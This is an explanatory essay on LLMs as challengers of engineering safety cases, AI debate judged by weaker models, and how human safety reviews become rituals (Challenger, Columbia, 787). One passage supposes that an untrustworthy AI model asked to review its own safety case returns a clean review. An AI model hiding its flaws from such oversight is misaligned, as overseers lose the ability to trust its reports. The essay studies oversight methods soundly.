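Mazur could not get his power-line experts to debate, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Language models are available at any hour and can list twenty objections to a claim in seconds, so engineers have tried using them as challengers. The models find some real flaws, but someone has to separate these from objections that are vague, irrelevant or wrong.

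### From a diagram to a list of doubts

A safety case drawn in GSN has to become text first. Engineers usually write it as an indented outline in which each box keeps its label: G for a goal, S for a strategy and Sn for a solution, meaning an item of evidence. The infusion pump's case would look like this:

- **G1:** The pump never delivers more than the set maximum dose
  - **S1:** Argue from the interlock's design and its behaviour in trials
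    - **G2:** The interlock cuts the motor at the maximum
      - **Sn1:** Circuit analysis
    - **G3:** The interlock in the finished pump works as designed
      - **Sn2:** Report on 500 bench runs

Studies have used very different prompts, the written instructions to the model. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) used a very short one that gave the model the role of an expert safety analyst, supplied one claim at a time, and asked for every distinct defeater. The prompt included no evidence or description of the system. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) supplied the whole outline, an explanation of GSN, and one criterion to apply, such as whether the argument is well formed or whether it can be defeated. Its longer prompts also told the model to name each problem, describe it and suggest a repair, and the longest included a human-written review as an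 example.

A useful defeater covers what is wrong, where in the case it is wrong, and why that matters. Reviewers in one study marked each part 0 if it was missing, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. Here are two invented outputs for the pump, with the marks they might get.

| | Useful output | Empty output |
|---|---|---|
| What | The trials could not have detected a flow sensor that reads low (2) | The testing may be insufficient (1) |
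| Where | The link between G3 and Sn2 (2) | The safety case (0) |
| Why | The technicians read the dose from the sensor that triggers the interlock (2) | Insufficient testing could leave hazards undiscovered (1) |
| What an engineer could do next | Repeat the runs and weigh the fluid | Nothing in particular |

A model could produce the left-hand column only if its input included the test procedure. Given only the outline, it might still suggest that the sensor could be badly calibrated. That is a reasonable guess, but an engineer would still have to find out how the technicians took their readings.

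The engineer who sorts the list merges duplicates, makes vague entries specific, and gives a reason for keeping or rejecting each one. Each entry's defeater card should also note that a model raised the doubt.

### What the trials measured

Most of the published scores come from models that have since been overtaken, so they probably understate what a model could find in late 2026. The methods matter more than the scores, because a trial of a newer model could repeat the same mistakes. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024), a master's thesis from York University in Canada, reports an early trial. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a larger project that also had practising engineers try the output.

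| Trial | Models | Safety cases | How the researchers judged the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gohar and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Protection system of the Large Hadron Collider; a drone's battery | Against 123 defeaters written by people | More than half matched fully, more than a third partly, 17 missed |
| Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Cases drawn as eliminative arguments | Similarity to existing defeaters, and ratings of how reasonable each was | "Effective proficiency", in the author's words |
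| Viger, 2025 | GPT-4 | The same collider system; a car's cruise control | Reviewers' ratings, and a trial with eight practitioners | About 52% specific in all three parts; practitioners adopted about 32% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Four cases from medicine, cars and computing | One assessor's ratings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | With detailed prompts, 2.7 to 3.55 for usefulness in finding defeaters |

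GPT-3.5 at least partly matched 106 of the 123 human defeaters, which is impressive for a model that saw only the claims. But this count doesn't measure how much of its output was worth reading, and the model also produced redundant and far-fetched defeaters, including some about budget constraints. When the researchers kept asking for more, it supplied five plausible defeaters that they had missed, including one about birds attacking the drone, which does happen.

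Many of the 17 missed defeaters challenged an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider was that the protection system would trigger a beam dump only if it detected the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. The human analysts, but not the model, asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since another signal of similar frequency might be mistaken for it. This objection has the same form as the one about the pump's flow sensor, so the model might have listed many faults in the pump but missed the flaw in the evidence for its safety.

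*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, NASA, 2025) reviews 14 works on language models and assurance cases, only eight of which describe a test of whether the proposed use worked. Several of these tests asked the model about notation, including one by Khakzad Shahandashti with 22 questions, but the answers are in online manuals. Others compared the output with human work in papers that predate the model's training data, so the model may have been reproducing text it was trained on. The published cases were also small academic examples, much simpler than the documentation for a real aircraft.

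Some of the automatic similarity measures in the thesis pose another difficulty because they compare the wording of two texts. If a person had written "the sensor may read low" and a model wrote "nobody measured the dose independently", the model's objection would score low on such a measure, though it may be the better one.

The practitioners in Viger's trial found the generated defeaters clear and easy to review, and most useful as a check after they had made a first attempt themselves. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and about 23% only from people, which is a good argument for using both. However, the trial had only eight practitioners, and several of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, whose safety case software now includes the method.

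It is also unclear whether people agree on what a good defeater is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the ratings that two reviewers had given the GPT-4 defeaters from this project. They used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

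Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the cruise control, the two reviewers gave the same mark to the "why" part of 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance would produce 57% agreement, and kappa is about −0.02. Kappa for the other parts and the other system ranged from 0.15 to 0.44. If a company relies on one engineer to sort the list, the selection may therefore reflect that engineer's preferences as much as the quality of the doubts.

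Rohlinger and colleagues tried to solve this with software that learned from the defeaters the reviewers agreed on and then rated the disputed ones. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but this seems to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer, which is easy when the two disagree. Compared with each reviewer separately, the software scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top mark in 169 of 184 ratings, or 92%, while the reviewers gave it 55% and 68% of the time, so using the software as a filter would save the engineer very little reading.

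### A real pump case

Yu and colleagues ran each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt five times, producing 960 reviews. One case concerned a real type of infusion pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. Its diagram contains the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" with nothing underneath it. DeepSeek-R1 reported the gap and recommended adding test results or a hazard analysis. The finding is correct, but a reader could spot the gap by looking for boxes with no arrows leading out.

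A second goal in the diagram, about underinfusion, was also labeled G3, but it did have supporting evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals lacked evidence. The false finding had the same layout and confident tone as the true one, and much the same recommendation, so a reader could tell them apart only by checking the diagram.

The models were generally better at checking the form of an argument than at challenging it. With detailed prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.55 and 1.9 for usefulness (lower is better) when it checked form, for example by finding duplicate labels, but 2.7 and 3 when it looked for defeaters. The models also reported documents as missing when the documents existed but had not been given to them. The scores are one co-author's opinion, and Yu and colleagues could not calculate what share of the true flaws each model found because they had no agreed list of those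 flaws.

### Whether an invented doubt can do harm

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or state things that are untrue. Viger argues that this matters less for defeaters than for other parts of a safety case. If a model invents evidence that a pump is safe, someone may wrongly trust the pump. If it invents a doubt, an engineer checks and rejects it, so the mistake makes people too cautious but does not endanger anyone. Reviewers judged only about 5% of the model's defeaters to be beyond repair. Viger wants engineers to use the model to support their own search and to treat its output as questions.

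The argument holds if engineers have enough time to check every doubt properly. Suppose people reviewing the pump case list 20 doubts, of which seven are real, and a model lists 200, of which ten are real. An engineer with an eight-hour day to sort either list has 24 minutes for each doubt on the short list and 2.4 minutes for each on the long one. If the engineer recognises 90% of the real doubts with 24 minutes each but only half with 2.4, the short list leads to about six repairs and the long one to five. To do better with the long list, the engineer would have to recognise more than 63% of its real doubts.

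These numbers are invented, but the pressure is realistic. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim would remain unsupported until someone had dealt with all 200 open notes. An engineer who has rejected thirty empty objections in a row may read only half of the thirty-first, about the flow sensor, before rejecting it too.

An invented doubt can also lead to a worse pump. Suppose a model wrongly claims that nurses cannot hear the existing alarm. The designers might add a second alarm because it seems safe and may be quicker than disputing the claim, but nurses who hear more alarms may silence more of them, including the one that matters. So Viger's claim is reasonable for a short list that a careful person reviews, but much weaker for a long list or a hurried repair.

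Graydon and Lehman object more broadly that checking a model's output is a different task from thinking of defeaters, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking. They worry that automation will tempt people to skip the thinking, which is the hard part. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, allows that some cases may be good because people struggled to write them. If so, an engineer who receives a list of doubts may understand the pump less well than one who compiled a shorter list unaided. Viger's practitioners avoided some of this problem by making a first pass themselves before using the model.

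Graydon and Lehman also suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for people to use. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides material for one. It derives seven categories of defeater from six safety arguments in ten papers, including logical fallacies, problems in the operating environment, and weaknesses in the evidence. One entry covers tests that leave out realistic conditions, such as drone trials without turbulent wind. A reader who applied this entry to the pump would probably ask about the battery, the bag height and the nurses. A fair trial would therefore give engineers equal time with either the model or the checklist and count the real flaws they confirmed.

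### Debate before a weaker judge

A second model could argue against the first one's objections. In a debate, one model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a less capable model. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw in hundreds of test reports will recognise it when the challenger points to the page.

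For the pump, the defending model might cite the 500 clean runs. The attacking model would quote the instruction in the test procedure for technicians to read the dose from the pump's own sensor. The defender might reply that the factory calibrates every sensor, and the attacker might ask for the calibration records of the pumps in the trial. If the defender has none to offer, the judge can see this without having read any of the documents. This exchange resembles the dialogue between proposer and challenger in Yuan, Kelly and Xu's rules. The main differences are that a judge rules and the challenger can read everything the proposer can.

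In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read the same long story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge could not read the story. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, probably because a true answer is easier to support when the opponent can quote the text too.

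Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models as judges. Judges were again more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had been assigned an answer at random. But debate improved on judges answering alone mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

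A safety-case review has that difference in knowledge, which favours debate, but it lacks two other features of the story experiments. In those experiments, one of the two answers was always correct, so a judge who rejected the wrong answer had found the right one. In a review, the defender can win every exchange about the sensor while the pump remains dangerous because of the bag height, which neither model mentioned. The stories also contained the evidence needed to settle each question. In a review, a model can quote a test procedure, but if nobody has written down what nurses do on a ward, neither model can quote evidence about it, and the judge may prefer the more fluent guess.

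The attacking model also has to attack when the claim is sound, and may then present a minor gap as a serious one, as an assigned devil's advocate might. A judge who knows little about pumps is the least able to notice this, so a ruling against the claim should lead to a test or a search of the files before a redesign.

### When the challenger shares a source with the case

Companies may soon use the same model to write a safety case and to challenge it. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious flaw when it writes the case, and an independent reviewer also has a 10% chance of overlooking it. The chance that both miss it is 1%. But if the reviewer is the same model, it may overlook the flaw again for the same reason. If it misses 60% of the flaws that it missed as author, the combined chance is 6%. Asking the model to act as an expert safety analyst does not change its training,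 so it may still miss the same flaws.

A second model from another company might help. Yu and colleagues found that their four models agreed about as often as they would by chance when rating the same cases, with values of a related kappa measure between −0.16 and 0.15. The models could be noticing different things, which would make a second one valuable, but the ratings could equally be mostly noise. Comparing the defeaters themselves, and having an engineer check which are right, would help distinguish these explanations.

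Another problem arises when a developer uses an AI model, or a close relative of it, to challenge the safety case for that model. If the case claims that the model is trustworthy, a review that finds no problems is useful only if the claim is already true, because an untrustworthy model could return the same review. A defeater from the model can still be useful because people can check it. For example, if the model finds that two tests of its abilities use the same questions, anyone with the test files can confirm this, and it counts against the case regardless of who found it.

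The developer also chooses the prompt, the documents and the number of runs. Yu and colleagues repeated every review five times because a model can give different answers to the same request. If a developer reports only one of five runs, a reader cannot tell whether the other four raised an important objection. To check the result, an outside reviewer would need the exact model version, the full prompt and the output of every run. The reviewer could then give the same safety case to a model from a different company.

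## When a challenge raises confidence without testing the claim

A developer who asks a language model for five reviews of a safety case and reports only the mildest creates unjustified confidence in the case. Human reviewers can also do this without hiding anything. This happens when they read the case, ask hard questions, write down the answers and sign the form, but would have done the same if the case had a fatal flaw.

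In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence out of proportion to what they learn about real problems. They studied the battery failures on the Boeing 787, the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and the deaths of four installers in an Australian home insulation programme. In all four cases, people had carried out safety checks directly relevant to what later went wrong.

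Rae and Alexander counted a check as blind only if somebody had expected it to give new information about safety and it left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. A thorough challenge to a safe pump may also leave beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander could tell the difference because they knew how each case had ended. A manager with a clean review report has no accident to refer to, and has to ask what the challengers would have reported if the pump had been dangerous.

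The study covers only accidents, with no comparison group of projects that went well, and Rae and Alexander offer the causes it proposes as cautious hypotheses. But they think the conditions they describe are common in organisations that work with dangerous systems.

### How a challenge becomes a ritual

People often know the result of a review in advance. Australian officials treated 1 July 2009 as a fixed start date for the insulation programme, so a serious objection could not delay it. Early discussions covered installers' training and safety at work, but after two workshops and a month of drafting, neither topic appeared in the final risk register. Officials then told the minister they had a comprehensive risk assessment. The outside consultants later said they had only run the meetings and had relied on the officials to identify the risks. The officials said they had relied on the consultants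 as experts.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes a related habit. As audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for controlling its work, and looked less at the work itself. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Power called the result "rituals of verification". Such an auditor could confirm that the pump company has a challenge procedure, a trained chair and a complete log without learning whether anyone asked how the technicians measured the dose.

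A challenge also becomes a ritual when the challengers have only the proposer's evidence. GS Yuasa, which made the 787's batteries, drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit and concluded that the failure would not spread to other cells. Only one such test was properly documented. Thales, which designed the part of the electrical system containing the batteries, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The resulting assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, the chance of even one failure in the first 52,000 hours was about five in a million, but two batteries failed in that time. Each reviewer was reassured by the previous approval but had no better evidence that a failure would stay inside one cell.

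Reviewers can close an objection by rewording it. In 1992 insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and caused the largest area of tile damage seen up to then. NASA staff opened a hazard report and later closed it as an "accepted risk". In the insulation programme, some participants used the word "fraud" for incompetent and unsafe installation, but officials took it to mean financial fraud and ordered checks of paperwork. The pump company could likewise close its entry by changing "nurses silence the alarm" to "alarm response is covered by training", even though nurses would still be silencing the alarm.

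A proposer can also answer an objection with a plan that nobody could carry out. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). One of his examples is the oil industry's plans for cleaning up a very large spill at sea, which the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 showed to be unworkable. He argues that they mainly serve to convince outsiders that an organisation controls something it doesn't. A challenger who checks only that the plan is complete and assigns someone to each step will not find out whether it can be carried out. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has ever done what the plan describes at that scale.

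In the last mechanism, the dissenter stays in the discussion. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House, saw this happen to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) calls it the "domestication of dissenters". Once George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given his side a full hearing, but the war continued to grow.

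The psychologist Irving Janis drew on Thomson's account for his theory of how close-knit groups suppress doubt. In *Groupthink*, Janis says the group tolerated a dissenter as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not attack the basic assumptions behind earlier decisions. President Johnson greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Someone who challenges the pump's safety case but always complains about the alarm, and never about the interlock, could become equally welcome.

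Ball's dissent was sincere. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) recounts that he had already warned President Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. By the end of 1966 there were more. Experiments suggest that role-played dissent can harden an audience's views while sincere dissent opens them, but Ball's sincerity did not protect him, because his listeners could discount his opinion before he gave it. Janis still recommends that someone play devil's advocate whenever a group weighs alternatives, a role close to the one that neutralised Ball. He also proposes a "second-chance" meeting after a provisional agreement, which seems harder to neutralise because every member states his remaining doubts, rather than leaving doubt to one person. Thomson also allows that the war might have grown faster if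 Ball had kept quiet.

### NASA's flight readiness reviews

Before each shuttle launch, NASA held a formal flight readiness review in which the people responsible for each part of the shuttle had to defend its readiness to four successive levels of management. These reviews repeatedly covered the O-rings, rubber rings that sealed the joints of the two solid rocket boosters against hot gas. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint leaked and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

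According to slides by NASA (2021), in October 1977 the agency had serious concerns about the joint and recommended a redesign. In September 1980 a certification review concluded that larger rings and thicker shims gave adequate margins. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. By the year before the accident, erosion had occurred on seven of nine flights.

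Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent nine years studying the decision to launch Challenger, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) that NASA had designed its review system to criticise, and she rejects the idea that the reviewers were lax. Specialists from other fields challenged the engineers' recommendation and sent them back to do more analysis. That analysis "tended always to support the initial recommendation", which she said was "dogma" by the time it reached the top.

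Her testimony explains how this could happen. The engineers at the lowest level saw the confusing evidence, but they had to agree on one position before their project manager could take it to higher levels, so much of the uncertainty was gone before anyone higher up asked questions. The same engineers then did the extra analysis. Reviewers higher up could criticise the analysis but had no way to uncover a basic error in it.

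Each approval also changed the standard for the next. Vaughan (1997), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes how all four levels of review certified the boosters as an acceptable risk before the first shuttle flight in 1981. This meant that the shuttle could fly and that engineers should fix the joint rather than redesign it. When erosion appeared, engineers analysed it, found that the joint could tolerate it, and accepted it. They could then justify somewhat worse erosion by extending the argument slightly. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Reviewers could question each small extension severely without reopening the decision it built on.

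Successful flights seemed to confirm the approvals. According to Hackaday's *Books You Should Read* (2017), which discusses the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, people at NASA commonly argued that a risk was safe to take again because the shuttle had already flown with it. Even after the accident, Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reported officials defending the launch criteria on the ground that they had always worked before. *Challenger* was lost on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight. If a joint failure had threatened one launch in 25, the chance of 24 successes would have been

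$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{25}\right)^{24} \approx 0.38$$

so a clean record was quite likely even with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted.

The demand for rigour also applied only to those arguing against the launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold but could not show a clear correlation between temperature and damage. One said that he couldn't prove the danger but knew the cold was "away from goodness in our data base", which others treated as an emotional argument. Sheila Widnall, a member of the *Columbia* board, observed that a flight with an anomaly counted as data in favour of flying, while a worry about the anomaly didn't count as data. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

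Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan objects that this implies a knowing gamble, whereas in her account the engineers and managers followed the rules and believed their own analysis. If she is right, punishing individuals would do little, and it would be better to have people who produce their own evidence. She suggested that safety staff track trends themselves and that outsiders regularly look at the work afresh. NASA already had an outside safety panel, which visited perhaps 30 times a year, but its members did not know about the pattern of erosion.

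Such reviews can still stop a launch. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes a later review, held after an X-ray of the shuttle *Endeavour* revealed a damaged fuel-system valve in December 2008. The next flight slipped from February to March 2009 while engineers studied the problem.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean result means that the challenge ended with no flaw found. Its value depends on *q*, the chance that the challenge finds a flaw if the argument contains one. Suppose a manager thinks, before the challenge, that the pump argument is 80% likely to be sound, and that the challengers never reject a sound argument. A sound argument then always gets a clean result, and a flawed one gets it with probability 1 − *q*. After a clean result, the chance that the argument is sound is

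$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2(1-q)}$$

The table adds a manager who starts with even odds.

| Chance of finding a flaw that exists (*q*) | Confidence after a clean result, starting from 80% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 91% |

A challenge with a *q* of 0.1 should barely change a manager's estimate of the chance of a flaw. The harm comes when the manager mistakes it for a challenge with a *q* of 0.9, which produces the same report with the same signatures. The manager then believes that the chance of a flaw is about 2.4%, when it is really about 18%.

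A reviewer's severity doesn't show whether his reviews test the claim. Engineers might dread a reviewer who rejects half of all cases at random, but he passes flawed and sound cases equally often, so the ones he passes are still only 80% likely to be sound, as they were before review. The formula misses this because it assumes there are no false alarms, and a company can check that assumption only by finding out which of the reviewer's objections were right.

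A flaw also counts as found here only if the finding reaches the people who decide. If the pump's challengers spot 90% of flaws but only one finding in nine reaches those people intact after rewording and summary, *q* is back to 0.1. NASA's trouble with the O-rings was largely of this kind. Its engineers had identified the weakness more than eight years before the accident.

Repeated approvals mislead in a similar way. Suppose four levels of review each have an even chance of noticing a flaw. If they worked independently, all four would miss it one time in sixteen, and four clean results would raise the manager's confidence from 80% to 98%. If all four rely on the same analysis and would miss the same flaw, the last three reviews add nothing, and the manager's confidence should be 89%.

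### Estimating what the challengers miss

The direct way to estimate *q* is to plant flaws. The pump company could give the challengers a copy of the case with ten deliberate mistakes in it, such as a report from an older model of the pump or a subclaim with no evidence. If they catch seven, their estimated rate is 70%, but with only ten planted flaws, that result is reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In the formula, that range gives a confidence of 86% to 98% after a clean result, assuming that the case, if flawed, has only one flaw. Several flaws would give the challengers more chances to find one.

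Planting flaws also helps to estimate how many real ones remain. If the challengers who caught seven of the ten planted mistakes also found 14 real ones, and real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, the case probably had about 20 real mistakes and still contains six. That assumption is generous, because an employee who spends only an afternoon planting flaws will choose missing references and wrong dates, while the mistake that matters may be a sensor that nobody thought to doubt. The company should tell the challengers that planted flaws exist, keep a sealed list of them, and remove every one before anybody signs the case.

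Two teams working separately can estimate the total number of flaws in a safety case without anyone planting flaws. If they find 12 and 10 real flaws, with 6 in common, the capture-recapture method used to count fish gives an estimate of 20 in all. The same counts can be used to estimate each team's detection rate. The first team caught 6 of the 10 flaws the second team found, or 60%, and the second caught 6 of the 12 the first team found, or 50%.

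The estimated total is too low when the teams think alike. Suppose the pump case contains 40 flaws, 20 that an electronics engineer might notice and 20 that only someone who has worked on a ward would notice. Two teams of electronics engineers might find 12 and 10 of the first kind, with 6 in common, and correctly conclude that there are 20 flaws of the kind they can see. But 24 of the 40 flaws remain unfound, and the first team found 30% of the total.

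Making one team entirely of nurses would uncover more of the flaws but make the estimated total too high. If the teams found 12 and 10 flaws with only one in common, the estimate would be 120. False objections also inflate the estimate, because two teams rarely make the same one, so someone has to check the lists before counting. A high estimate is a reason to keep looking, but a low one may only mean that the teams had the same training.

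### Signs of a live challenge

Few companies will plant flaws in every safety case, so an outsider usually has to judge a challenge from the records. Rae and Alexander suggest asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. American bank regulators similarly judged whether challenge was effective by whether it changed the bank's models, but there are obvious ways to fake either kind of change.

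| Sign | How the pump company could fake it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The makers withdraw a claim | Include an extravagant claim, such as "the pump cannot fail", for the challenger to strike out | Whether the top claim, or anything that supports it, changed |
| The makers change the design | Hold back a change that they had already planned and credit it to the challenge | The date on the first drawing or purchase order |
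| The company delays a decision | Announce a launch date with two spare weeks in it | Whether anyone used the delay to collect new evidence |

Even real design changes can mislead. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA's engineers responded to the O-ring problem with repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. An inspector counting design changes might have been impressed, but the verdict that the joint was an acceptable risk didn't change. The company also shouldn't set a target for withdrawn claims, because that would only encourage it to write bad claims that it could withdraw.

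A prediction written before the challenge is harder to fake. The pump's makers could list the objections and the outcome they expect, and give the list to someone outside the project. If the challengers raise nothing else and the outcome matches, the company has learned little from the meeting. But an expected objection can still be a good one that nobody has answered, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case complained. The makers could also defeat the method by listing every objection they can imagine, though they would then have to explain a long list of doubts.

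If the pump challengers keep their own notes, an easier check is for an auditor to compare them with the official minutes and look for doubts that appear weaker in the minutes. In the inquiry into the insulation programme, an industry representative recalled an official answering a safety concern with words to the effect of "okay, we will note that and move on". The minutes did not record the exchange that way.

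### What rituals are good for

A predictable challenge may still make the pump safer, because engineers who expect hard questions prepare for them. The head of testing might reread the bench procedure the week before the meeting, notice where the dose readings came from, and order new runs. The challengers would then report a clean result without ever learning of the flaw. Suppose such preparation fixes half of the flawed arguments. The share of sound arguments then rises from 80% to 90% before anyone asks a question, and a clean result from a challenge with a *q* of 0.1 raises the manager's confidence only from 90% to 91%.

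Ceremony also makes clear who is responsible. Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the *Columbia* board, described the reviews that NASA adopted after *Challenger*, in which hundreds of people met in one room and managers signed for their own organisations' work and explained every exception. He called this an "eyeball-to-eyeball commitment". A manager who has to sign in front of colleagues may check something he would have let pass in an email, and after an accident investigators know whom to ask. Large organisations also need a formal way to settle the thousands of engineering questions that, as Gehman pointed out, have to be decided below the top.

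But Vaughan replied that the earlier reviews had worked in much the same way, with a signature at every level, and *Columbia* was lost under the later ones. Signatures can even weaken responsibility if each manager signs because the level below has signed. Engineers who have been through many challenges that changed nothing will also prepare for the next one by improving their slides rather than rechecking the claim.

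A company can keep holding the challenge meeting for these purposes if it is careful about what it claims the meeting shows. The signed form can go into the safety case as a record of who is accountable for the pump. But the company can cite the meeting as evidence that the argument is sound only if it has some estimate of how often those challengers catch a flaw when there is one.
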